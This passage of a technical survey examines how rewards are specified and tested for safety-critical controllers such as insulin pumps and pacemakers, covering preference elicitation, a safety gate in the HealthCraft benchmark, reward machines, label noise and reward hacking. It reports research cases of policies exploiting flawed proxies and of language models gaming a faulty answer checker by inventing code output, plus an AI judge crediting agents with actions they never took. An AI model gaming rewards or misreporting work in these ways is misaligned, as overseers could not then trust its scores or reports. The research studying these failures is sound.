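The program looks for a question whose answer varies most across the remaining pairs of weights. Asking whether a low hour is worse than 3 high hours would be useless now, since every remaining pair implies the same answer. Asking whether it is worse than 12 high hours would help. This version assumes the answers contain no errors. For noisy answers, EARS uses the Bradley-Terry model and asks for comparisons on which several fitted models give different predictions.

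Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured alignment by ranking 500 simulated traces with the learned reward and with the true one, then comparing the rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. With 2,000 noisy comparisons generated from the true reward, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on two insulin goals and 0.73 and 0.94 on two pandemic goals. Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.74 means 87% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

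The paper also compares EARS with asking a language model, Gemini 3, to write the reward directly. Both methods started from the same description of the goal. For EARS, the language model read the description and answered the comparison questions itself. A careful person might write the "realistic" description, while the "very detailed" one came from a language model that had seen the true reward's code.

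| Goal | Realistic: direct | Realistic: EARS | Very detailed: direct | Very detailed: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, without the political penalty | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

For the patient's health, direct writing scored 0.16 with no description, so the very detailed description made almost no difference. The scores varied a lot between the three runs, but detail also made almost no difference with other goals. Detail did help when the goal was simple, such as average traffic speed, where the score rose from 0.67 with no description to a perfect 1.00.

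The detailed description of the health goal gives the exact weight of insulin relative to glucose risk, but it describes the risk formula only as a "non-linear transformation". The language model had to guess the shape of the curve, which determines how much worse a glucose reading of 50 is than one of 70. Judging which of two outcomes is better may be easier than reconstructing the formula.

EARS was unreliable on a traffic goal that combined speed with safe distances. It scored 0.20 with the very detailed description, and with the realistic description it did worse than writing the reward directly. But its reward is easier to inspect than a neural network because it is a short list of functions with one weight each. A clinician could see that it penalizes a low hour 12 times as heavily as a high one, and object.

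### A gate for safety rules

Weights always allow trade-offs. If one low hour counts as much as 12 high hours, a controller can make up for a low by avoiding enough highs. Some errors should not be offset by good performance elsewhere, so *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) adds a gate that an agent must pass before its score counts. *HealthCraft* is a simulated emergency department in which a language model looks up records, orders treatment and arranges transfers. It has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. For example, the agent must not order a blood thinner for a patient who may have a tear in the aorta.

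The reward for a run is:

- 0, if the run fails any safety-critical criterion
- criteria satisfied ÷ total criteria, otherwise

The models in Dent's tests often satisfied 10 of the 11 criteria in a task but failed a safety-critical one. A plain average would give such a run 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, but the gate gives it 0. A clumsy run that meets every safety-critical criterion but only 5 of the 11 overall gets 0.45 under both. Training on the gated reward would therefore favour the clumsy run over the skilful one with the dangerous order, while the average would favour the reverse.

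Dent tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The two models failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% and 34.0% of runs, respectively. On long, multi-step tasks, they typically met around half of the criteria but hardly ever passed the gate, so nearly every run scored 0. This would be a problem in training, because a learner that went from ten dangerous errors to one would still score 0 and get no signal that it had improved.

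A shield blocks a forbidden action before it happens, whereas a gate withholds the reward afterwards. With a gate, a policy can still take the forbidden action during training, and a trained policy can take it again in a situation that training did not cover.

The gate depends on accurate checks. Where possible, Dent's program checks a criterion against a log of everything the agent did. For most criteria, another language model reads the run and decides whether the agent met them. To test this judge, Dent rewrote 44 of the criteria as fixed checks of the log and graded the same runs again. The two methods disagreed in 63 of 264 cases. In 46 of these, the judge had passed the agent for something that did not appear in the log. Six of the disagreements concerned safety-critical criteria, and in five of the six the judge credited the agent with a required action it had not taken, so the gate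 stayed open when it should have closed.

Software errors can also keep a gate closed. An earlier version of the program discarded part of what the agents had entered, which made some safety-critical criteria impossible to satisfy. After Dent fixed this and five other faults, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 0.730 to 0.634. Supporters hold that hard limits should not depend on learned scores, which is a reason to use the log wherever it shows whether a criterion was met. Dent recommends replacing the judge with a fixed check for 10 of the 44 criteria.

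*HealthCraft* has so far been used only to evaluate models. Dent warns against training on its current reward because this would reward models for behavior they have already learned and teach them little about when to hold back in general. On ten extra tasks where the right decision was to hold back, the models met 92.9% of the criteria, mostly because earlier training had already taught them to avoid the specific actions in question. They also made real errors on these tasks. In four of six runs, a model ordered an insulin infusion for a condition caused by alcohol, for which insulin is the wrong treatment.

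### When nobody has written the limits

A gate or a shield needs a rule to enforce, and sometimes nobody has written one. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer safety limits from examples of safe behaviour. The demonstrators can have different goals, such as turning left or right when driving, as long as they all keep to the same limits.

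The method records each demonstrator's average feature totals and assumes that every hidden limit is a cap on some weighted sum of them. Suppose one safe pump controller averages 0.5 low hours and 6 high hours a day, and another averages 1 and 3. If both stay under such a cap, so does any mixture of them, such as 0.75 low hours and 4.5 high hours. The method accepts all the mixtures and rejects everything else.

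This is very cautious. The algorithm has no information that low or high hours are bad, so it would reject a controller with 0.5 low hours and 3 high hours, even though that controller is at least as good as both demonstrators on each count. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set is certain to be safe without further information. More varied demonstrations enlarge the set.

They also proved that inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety here. Under a cap, the best policy sometimes has to choose between actions at random to reach the cap exactly. An ordinary reward always has a best policy that does not choose at random, and that policy may exceed the cap.

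In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned safety limits from demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It found safe policies, and with about 200 demonstrations they also performed well. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. When the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the junction. An insulin pump has no such fallback, because giving no insulin is also a treatment decision.

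Lindner and colleagues assume that every demonstration is safe and that somebody has already chosen the right features. Their limits apply to averages. A controller that averages 0.75 hours of low blood sugar a day could keep most days free of lows but cause a dangerous low every week or two, so a device would still need a written limit on each low.

### Simulated judges

Software generated nearly all the preferences behind these results. For reward repair, a program calculated each trace's true total reward and chose the better trace with some random error. In the tomato world, performance held up when the researchers made the choices slightly noisier but fell when they doubled the noise. At that level, the program was right only 75% of the time on pairs it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time.

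Real judges may also base their choices on different things than the program does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites earlier work which found that people comparing short clips give more weight to the quality of the decisions than to the rewards that followed. A clinician might prefer a controller that dosed sensibly before an unannounced snack over one that dosed badly and got lucky. The researchers used long traces partly to reduce this difference, but long traces are harder to read. In the insulin task, each one covers up to 160 hours of glucose readings. At a minute per pair, one round of 1,521 comparisons would take a clinician more than 25 hours.

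EARS uses shorter questions, but some of them describe impossible situations. It draws each feature separately, so a question could describe a week with 100 hours of low glucose and 150 hours of high glucose, although a week has only 168 hours. A program can score that week, but it is unknown whether a clinician could give a meaningful answer about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a study with experts to find out.

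## Rules that do not fix a single correct action

A program can judge traces only by a rule that somebody has written, and Komp and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a written rule is enough for a pacemaker. They state that "pacing guidelines do not follow a deterministic process" and conclude that a robust reward has to be a learned one. They do not explain what they mean by "deterministic", and at least four things in pacing could fail to be deterministic:

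| What is non-deterministic | Meaning | Pacing example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | It permits several actions in the same situation | The device may pace the ventricle at any time from 100 to 200 ms after an atrial beat |
| The automaton | The same event can lead to several next states | After an atrial beat, the automaton can move to "natural beat next" or to "paced beat next" |
| The reward or label | The same behaviour can get different scores | A cardiologist mislabels one trace in ten at random |
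| The patient | The same action can have different results | The atrioventricular node conducts some beats and blocks others |

Most of these turn out to be no obstacle to writing the reward by hand.

### Writing a permissive rule

A permissive rule is about as easy to write as a strict one. Let a stand for an atrial beat, p for a ventricular pace, and b for any beat or pace in either chamber. In duration calculus, with times in milliseconds, the rule in the table becomes:

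□[(⌈a⌉• ⌢ ⌈¬b⌉ ⌢ ⌈p⌉•) → 100 ≤ ℓ ≤ 200]

If the next event after an atrial beat is a ventricular pace, it must come 100 to 200 ms later. Changing the condition to ℓ = 200 would make the rule strict. A second formula is needed to stop the device from leaving out the pace.

With 50 ms ticks, a reward machine for both formulas needs only four states between the atrial beat and the end of the window. Each cell gives the next state and the reward. "Done" means the ventricle has beaten, and f is the state for mistakes.

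| State | Time since atrial beat | No event | Natural beat | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 50 ms | u₂, 0 | done, 0 | f, −1 |
| u₂ | 100 ms | u₃, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |
| u₃ | 150 ms | u₄, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |
| u₄ | 200 ms | f, −1 | done, 0 | done, 0 |

Every cell has one next state and one reward, so the machine is deterministic, but the controller can still pace at 100, 150 or 200 ms without losing any reward. The relaxed AV interval that Dole and colleagues used in 2023 was a written rule of this kind.

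Komp and colleagues' experiment used a strict rule. They define an error as a difference between the device's action and the expected action at that tick, which assumes that only one action is correct. The controller they extracted also had exactly one valid action in each state. Their experiment therefore gives no evidence that a permissive rule needs a learned reward.

A classifier would have learned a relaxed rule poorly from this training data. The good traces came from an automaton that always paced at the end of the AV interval, and any extra pace that the program inserted earlier counted as an error. Under the relaxed rule, a pace halfway through the interval would be correct, but a classifier trained on these traces would learn to reject it. To learn the relaxed rule, it would need good traces with paces throughout the permitted range.

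### A heart that varies

Komp and colleagues may have meant that hearts are unpredictable. A Markov decision process already allows for this, because its transition function gives a probability for each possible next state. The reward function only has to score what happens, so nobody has to know the outcome in advance. In the four-state machine above, a natural beat at 150 ms leads to "done", and silence at 150 ms leads to u₄.

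Komp and colleagues' simulated heart also varied at random, but the hand-written automaton still produced all 5,000 traces treated as correct.

A written rule can also account for differences between patients by using measurements from each one. The reward that Dole and colleagues wrote depends on how long the patient's atrioventricular node takes to conduct a beat, so the same formula favours different pacing times for different patients.

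### Choosing among permitted actions

A permissive rule leaves open which of the permitted actions is best, so the controller needs a second reward to choose among them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest average second reward among those most likely to satisfy the rule.

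Suppose controllers A and B always obey the pacing rule and score 5 and 8 for comfort, while controller C breaks the rule in one run out of 100 and scores 20. Ranking the controllers by rule compliance first and comfort second selects B. A weighted sum of compliance and comfort could select C, depending on the weights.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that their algorithm works for rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can break, such as "keep returning to a natural rhythm". But a single early pace permanently breaks the upper rate limit. For such limits, a shield can block the forbidden actions while the second reward ranks the rest. Engineers can write that reward by hand, as Dole and colleagues did, or learn it.

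### Automata that require a guess

A non-deterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one path through its states is acceptable. A program checking a finished trace can try every path, but a controller in training has to pick one as it goes. In the non-deterministic reward machines of Kazemi and colleagues, each choice the controller makes combines an action for the environment with a next state for the machine.

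One such rule requires a ventricular beat, natural or paced, after every atrial beat. After each atrial beat, one automaton for this rule moves either to state N, where only a natural beat continues the path, or to state P, where only a pace does. If the wrong event occurs, the path ends and the automaton rejects it. Every trace that obeys the rule has one path with all the right choices, so the automaton expresses the rule correctly.

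Now suppose that the atrioventricular node conducts each beat independently with probability ½, and that the device may pace only after the natural wave has had time to arrive. A controller that paces whenever the wave does not arrive always satisfies the rule. But it must choose between N and P before it can detect whether the wave arrives. Its chance of choosing correctly on ten beats in a row is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and its chance of choosing correctly forever is 0.

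Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, define the automata that avoid this problem by comparing two probabilities:

- PSem is the highest probability, over all policies, that the trace obeys the rule.
- PSyn is the highest probability that the automaton accepts the path when the controller has to choose it step by step.

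PSyn never exceeds PSem. An automaton is good for MDPs if the two are equal in every Markov decision process. The guessing automaton is not good for MDPs, because with the unreliable node PSem is 1 and PSyn is 0.

A reward from such an automaton can also favour bad behaviour. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), rewards the controller each time the path passes through an "accepting" transition of the automaton. The nth reward is ζⁿ⁻¹, where ζ is slightly below 1, so the total can approach but never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − ζ). If the automaton is good for MDPs and ζ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest expected total is also the most likely to satisfy the rule.

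Suppose the guessing automaton rewards each correct guess, with ζ = 0.99, and the device may now pace early. One controller waits for the natural wave and paces only if the wave does not arrive. Its expected total is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.99. A second controller always chooses P and paces before the wave can arrive, so its guess is always correct and its total approaches 100. Both controllers obey the rule, but training would favour the second, which overrides every natural beat.

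The repair is to merge N and P into a single state, "waiting for the ventricle", from which either event leads to the next state. Both controllers then earn the same total, and a second reward can favour natural beats. Deterministic automata are always good for MDPs because they offer no choice of path. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2022) shows a similar repair for a rule that a random process satisfies with probability 1. A guessing automaton gives a calculated probability of 0, while a deterministic automaton for the same rule gives 1.

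Some of the choices an automaton leaves to the controller are harmless. For example, a rule might require the heart to eventually settle into a natural rhythm and stay in it. An automaton for this rule can let the controller decide when to declare the rhythm settled, and reject any paced beat after that. Declaring too early is a mistake, but the controller can wait until the rhythm has settled, and waiting carries no penalty. After the declaration, the automaton offers no further choices. Hahn and colleagues list automata of this type, under some side conditions, as good for MDPs.

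Omega-regular rules are rules about endless traces that finite automata can check. Kazemi and colleagues note that every such rule has an automaton that is good for MDPs. An engineer therefore never has to give up a written omega-regular rule because of the guessing problem, but may have to rewrite it. Most pacemaker rules avoid the problem because each timer starts from an event that has already happened.

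### Rewards with random noise

An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed number for each state and input, so it cannot describe a reward that varies at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) replaces the fixed number with a probability distribution from which the reward is drawn. The new machine is a tuple (V, v₀, 2^P, O, δ, σ). The states V, the starting state v₀, the inputs 2^P and the next-state function δ work as in an ordinary reward machine, so the next state is not random. O is a finite set of probability distributions over rewards, and σ assigns one of them to each state and input.

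Suppose a sensor estimates how much blood the heart pumps after each pace. After a well-timed pace, the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and after a badly timed one, it falls between 0.3 and 0.7. A stochastic reward machine can track the timing and assign the right range to each pace.

Two such machines are equivalent in expectation if, for every sequence of events, their rewards have the same average at every step. Corazza and colleagues prove that equivalent machines lead to the same optimal policy, because a policy's expected return depends only on average rewards. Noise alone is therefore no reason to learn the reward. An engineer who knows the two averages can write a reward machine that gives a reward of exactly 1 for a well-timed pace and 0.5 for a badly timed one, and the best controller will be the same.

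If nobody knows the averages, or even which histories matter, an algorithm can infer the machine. Corazza and colleagues' method assumes a known limit on the noise, ε, equal to half the width of the widest distribution. It works as follows:

1. The agent trains with the current guess at the machine and records the events and rewards.
2. If a reward differs from the predicted average by more than ε, the trace contradicts the guess.
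3. The algorithm first tries to repair the guess by changing its averages. If that fails, a constraint solver looks for the smallest machine that fits every contradictory trace so far.
4. The algorithm re-estimates the averages from the recorded rewards, and training starts again.

In the sensor example, ε is 0.2. If the current guess predicts an average of 1 for every pace, a reading of 0.4 contradicts it, and the algorithm has to separate well-timed from badly timed paces.

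The method also requires two reward distributions to have the same average if their ranges both fit inside an interval of width 2ε. The sensor example meets this condition because no interval of width 0.4 covers both 0.3–0.7 and 0.8–1.2. Corazza and colleagues give a pair of uniform distributions that violates it, one from 0.1 to 0.2 and one from 0 to 1. Here ε is 0.5 and both ranges fit between 0 and 1, but the averages are 0.15 and 0.5. When the condition holds and the agent keeps exploring, the inferred machine converges to one that is equivalent in expectation to the real reward.

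The experiments used two small simulated worlds, with ten runs per algorithm. In Mining, an agent has to find equipment, then ore, then a market where prices vary. In Harvest, it has to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The experiments compared the method with an existing algorithm for noise-free reward machines and with a simple baseline that replayed each contradictory trace several times and averaged the rewards.

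| World | New method | Replay and average | Noise-free algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Reached the best policy fastest | Slower, with 20 replays per trace | Ran out of time |
| Harvest | Learned the best policy | Got stuck collecting 5 replays per trace | Ran out of time |
| Either world without noise | Equally good | Equally good | Equally good |

In Mining, the noise-free algorithm treated random variation as a pattern and built larger and larger machines to fit it. The baseline failed in Harvest because the same sequence of events rarely happened twice. A patient's heart would pose the same problem, because nobody can make it repeat an exact history.

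### Random events with lasting effects

In *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) use reward machines in which each pair of state and input has a fixed reward but leads to a random next state. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee from a coffee machine with a 10% chance of being faulty. When the robot collects the coffee, the reward machine moves to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 or a "weak coffee" state with probability 0.1. Delivering the coffee then earns a reward of 1 from the good state or 0 from the weak state.

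The difference matters when one random event affects several later rewards. Suppose a pacing lead has a 10% chance of slipping overnight, and a slipped lead fails all three of the next day's checks, with a reward of −1 for each failure. A probabilistic reward machine gives a total of −3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A stochastic reward machine could draw the reward for each check separately, with a 10% chance of −1 each time. The expected total is −0.3 in both cases. But a controller that could strengthen its pulses after the first failed check would need the information that failures occur together, and only the first machine contains it.

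Kazemi and colleagues' broader definition allows one machine to have both non-deterministic and probabilistic transitions. The next state is random at probabilistic transitions, so the controller can guess wrong only at non-deterministic ones, where it chooses the next state.

Velasquez and colleagues infer their machines by having an agent reproduce chosen sequences of events many times, which would be impossible with a patient. They also describe a version that only requires observing an existing policy. After 10,000 coffee deliveries, the inferred machine showed that some deliveries earned no reward, which might lead an operator to inspect the coffee machine. Because the policy never stepped on the office's decorations, the inferred machine had no entry for this, even though stepping on them fails the task.

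### Random errors in labels

Suppose the true reward r is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a faulty one, and a labeller gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. A correct action gets a 1 with probability 1 − e, and a faulty one with probability e. The expected label is therefore:

(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

With e = 0.1, correct actions get 0.9 on average and faulty ones 0.1. With e = 0.3, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3. At e = 0.5 the averages are equal, so the labels are useless, and above 0.5 faulty actions score higher on average.

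If every episode has T labelled steps, a policy's expected total under the noisy labels is eT + (1 − 2e) × its true total. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second preserves their order as long as e is below one half. The best policy under the noisy labels is then also the best under the true reward. Discounting does not change this, because the first term is still the same for all policies.

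When episodes vary in length, the first term favours long ones. Suppose a test ends as soon as the controller restores a normal rhythm. That step has a true reward of 1, and every other step has 0. Controller A restores the rhythm on the fifth step. Controller B never does, and the test stops after 50 steps. With e = 0.1:

| Controller | Steps | True total | Expected total with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
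| A | 5 | 1 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.1 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 5.0 |

Training on these labels would favour the controller that leaves the patient in the abnormal rhythm. An engineer who knows the error rate e can correct this by replacing each label with (label − e) ÷ (1 − 2e), whose average is exactly the true reward r. When e is 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125, and the expected totals return to 1 and 0. If two independent readings of the same traces disagree 18% of the time, e is 0.1, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

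Labellers may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the expected label as a + (1 − a − b)r, where a is the probability that a labeller accepts a faulty action and b is the probability that they reject a correct one. The true label r is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a faulty one. If a cardiologist accepts 20% of faulty paces and rejects 10% of correct ones, the expected label is 0.9 for a correct pace and 0.2 for a faulty one, which still preserves 70% of the true difference.

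The studies in the review concern language models, which developers often train with programs that check the answers to mathematics and coding problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this training mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it on Python programming. They found that training improves the model when 1 − a − b is positive, makes no systematic progress when it is zero, and makes the model worse when it is negative. In their theory, as long as the value is positive, errors in the labels only slow learning, and the model reaches the same final accuracy as with perfect labels.

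Real training runs are finite, so slower learning still lowers accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that with 1 − a − b = 0.3, models in that study scored about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 for clean labels. They also cite a test in which one model collapsed when 30% of its labels were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower progress.

The effect of random errors also depends on their pattern. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write programs and flipped 10% of test results in four ways that all gave the same expected reward. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, and scores fell less when the results for all the answers were flipped together than when they were flipped separately. The best scores were about 0.89 for whole-group flips and 0.85 to 0.86 for separate flips, against 0.90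 with clean results. Flipping a whole group reverses its comparison but leaves most groups unchanged, while separate flips scramble the order within many groups. Most of these comparisons used only one or two training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The convergence proof for Corazza and colleagues' algorithm does not apply to flipped labels, because it requires different rewards to be distinguishable. With e = 0.1, the labels for correct and faulty actions average 0.9 and 0.1, but both range from 0 to 1, which breaks this condition.

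### Errors that repeat

All of these results assume that an error depends only on whether the action was correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the particular input and output. A cardiologist who never notices a pace that falls just after a premature beat makes a systematic error, so asking for the same label 1,000 times would give the same wrong answer each time.

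Egashira and colleagues trained language models on decimal arithmetic and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting any answer that contained a certain word, right or wrong, did lasting damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

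A model can add "Certainly" to a correct solution, so that error only reduced the incentive to improve. With "python", the model learned to write code and then make up the code's output, in one case giving −33.054 where the correct answer was 79.637. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage, since training could collapse even when the rate was very low.

Extra labellers reduce random errors but not shared ones. If three cardiologists each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three learned the same mistaken rule, the majority is wrong whenever that rule applies. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes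 real label noise as often systematic and ambiguous, and treats wrong reference answers as a more persistent problem than faulty checking programs.

Errors in a written rule are always systematic. A rule that ignores natural beats will accept the same early pace every time. A trained classifier is also a fixed function, so its errors repeat too, even if the mistakes in its training labels were random. The formula e + (1 − 2e)r therefore describes a person who labels each trace afresh, but not a neural network with an error rate of e.

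This may help to explain how Komp and colleagues got correct pacemaker controllers from classifiers that made many errors. The controllers received only eight bits as input, while the classifiers graded logs of 20 to 100 steps. If a classifier's mistakes depended on details missing from those eight bits, a controller could not learn to trigger the mistakes, and they would have affected it much like random noise. A controller that received more of the heart's history could learn to trigger them.

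### When experts disagree

Two cardiologists can label the same trace differently without either making a mistake. Suppose half of a panel accepts a pace only at 150 ms after the atrial beat, and the other half only at 250 ms. A reward equal to the average label gives 0.5 to each of these times and 0 to the times between them, so a controller trained on it would pick one of the two. Averaging the recommended times instead would give 200 ms, which every member of the panel rejects.

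The right response depends on why the cardiologists disagree. If both times are safe, a permissive rule can allow both. If each time is right for a different kind of patient, the label depends on information missing from the trace, and more labels of the same trace will not supply it. If one cardiologist cares more about symptoms and the other about battery life, somebody has to decide how to weigh symptoms against battery life.

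Fitting a reward to comparisons hides these differences. If 60% of experts prefer trace A to trace B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a total reward that is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 higher. It would give the same result if the 60% only slightly preferred A and the other 40% thought A was dangerous.

### When the reward has to be learned

An engineer needs data when nobody knows a number or a ranking that the written reward requires. The blood-flow sensor is one example, because somebody has to measure its average reading after each kind of pace. Another is an old pacemaker whose requirements survive only in its behaviour. Neither need arises from a lack of determinism. Komp and colleagues also argue for learning because people make mistakes when they translate requirements into logic, but that argument applies equally to strict rules.

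The clearest case in pacing is a patient whose ventricles contract well but fill poorly, because the best heart rate for that patient may be unknown. Engineers can set lower and upper limits and use the patient's reports to learn which rate between them works best. Suppose the patient marks each day as good or bad, and unrelated causes such as a poor night's sleep flip 30% of the marks. The measured difference in the share of good days between two heart rates shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its true size. If roughly half the days are good, detecting the difference takes about 1 ÷ 0.4², or six times, as many days. If the patient also sleeps worse at one of the two rates for some reason unrelated to the pacing, extra days will not remove the resulting error.

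## Which kind of reward fails worse when it is optimised

Training can turn a rare error in the reward into a common one. If an insulin pump's reward function scores one unusual glucose pattern too highly, a policy that produces the pattern by chance gets extra reward, and training makes the pattern more frequent. Supporters of learned rewards expect this to affect hand-written rewards more, because people leave things out and a capable policy will eventually exploit an omission. Supporters of hand-written rewards expect the opposite, because a learned reward is reliable only on behaviour that resembles its training examples, and optimisation produces behaviour that does not. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe both dangers and suggest treating reward functions in general as proxies.

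### Nine written rewards with planted faults

Pan and colleagues ran the foundational experiment on hand-specified rewards in 2022. They defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies. They trained policies on each proxy, varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task, and measured how much true reward the policies earned.

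| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
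| Pandemic rules | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari flying game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari flying game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward dropped suddenly because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size.

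One switch in behaviour occurred at a simulated motorway junction, where the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks merged their car into the traffic and slowed the others slightly, while large networks stopped it on the slip road. If merging slows all 20 cars to 27 metres per second, for example, the average is 27. If one car stops and the other 19 continue at 30, the average is 28.5, although the stopped car never arrives.

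In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The proxy reward had no term for the political damage from restricting people before they see signs of an outbreak.

Pan and colleagues also made policies stronger in other ways. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. The Atari proxy that underweights smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when they trained a policy for longer on a proxy with this fault, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A reward that passes a test with one controller can therefore fail once engineers train the controller for longer or let it choose doses more finely.

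Such faults are hard to notice in advance. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even while the policy was exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it gave a bad policy a higher alarm level than an acceptable one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

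The researchers planted the faults themselves, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often engineers' rewards fail. They also tested no learned rewards, so the experiment cannot show which kind fails worse.

The insulin result is easy to misread because later studies swapped the two rewards. Pan and colleagues (2022) trained on health risk and took cost as the true reward, with a patient who struggles to pay for insulin in mind. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained on cost and took health risk as the true reward, as did the work on reward repair. The "hacked" pump in the 2022 version therefore leaves the patient safer but with higher costs, whereas the later one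 harms the patient to save money, which is the failure a device engineer has to prevent.

### Why the true reward can drop suddenly

Karwowski and colleagues explain these drops with geometry. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure η(s, a), the discounted number of times it takes action a in situation s. The policy's expected return J is then a simple sum:

J = sum over all s and a of η(s, a) × R(s, a)

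The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function defines a direction in which training moves the policy. If the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first training steps usually increase both. Once the policy reaches the surface of the polytope, it can only move along a face, and movement that increases the proxy reward may reduce the true reward. The policy ends at a corner that can be far from the point on its path where the true reward was highest.

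Enlarging a network can make the true reward drop suddenly, because the larger network can represent controllers that the smaller one could not. Suppose controller A scores 5 on both the proxy and the true reward, B scores 7 on both, and C scores 8 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. If a small network can represent only A, a medium one can also represent B, and only a large one can represent C, then optimising the proxy gives a true reward of 5, then 7, then 1 as the network grows. Engineers could not have predicted the drop from the scores of A and B, because the proxy matches the true reward for both.

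Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in small artificial environments, using randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. That rate depends on how they generated the rewards, which did not involve engineers or clinicians. The effect was milder for agents that gave little weight to later rewards, but an insulin pump has to give them weight because insulin takes time to act.

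### How a 99% accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

The case against learned rewards starts from the fact that good behaviour is rare. Suppose a policy could behave in 10,000 different ways, of which 100 are good, and a classifier is 99% accurate on both good and bad behaviours. It accepts 99 of the 100 good ones and 1% of the 9,900 bad ones, which is also 99. A behaviour picked at random from those it accepts would have a 50% chance of being bad.

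A more capable policy makes the problem worse, because it can behave in more ways and most of the additional ways are bad. With 1,000,000 possible behaviours and the same 100 good ones, the classifier accepts 99 good behaviours and about 10,000 bad ones, so only 1% of what it accepts is good. In the smaller example, raising the share of accepted behaviours that are good to 99% would require a classifier that accepted only one of the 9,900 bad behaviours.

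These percentages are not predictions, because training does not pick at random among accepted behaviours. A policy that starts from good demonstrations may settle on a good behaviour before it finds a bad one that the classifier accepts. But if the classifier gives graded scores, training favours the highest score, so one bad behaviour with that score is enough to cause a failure.

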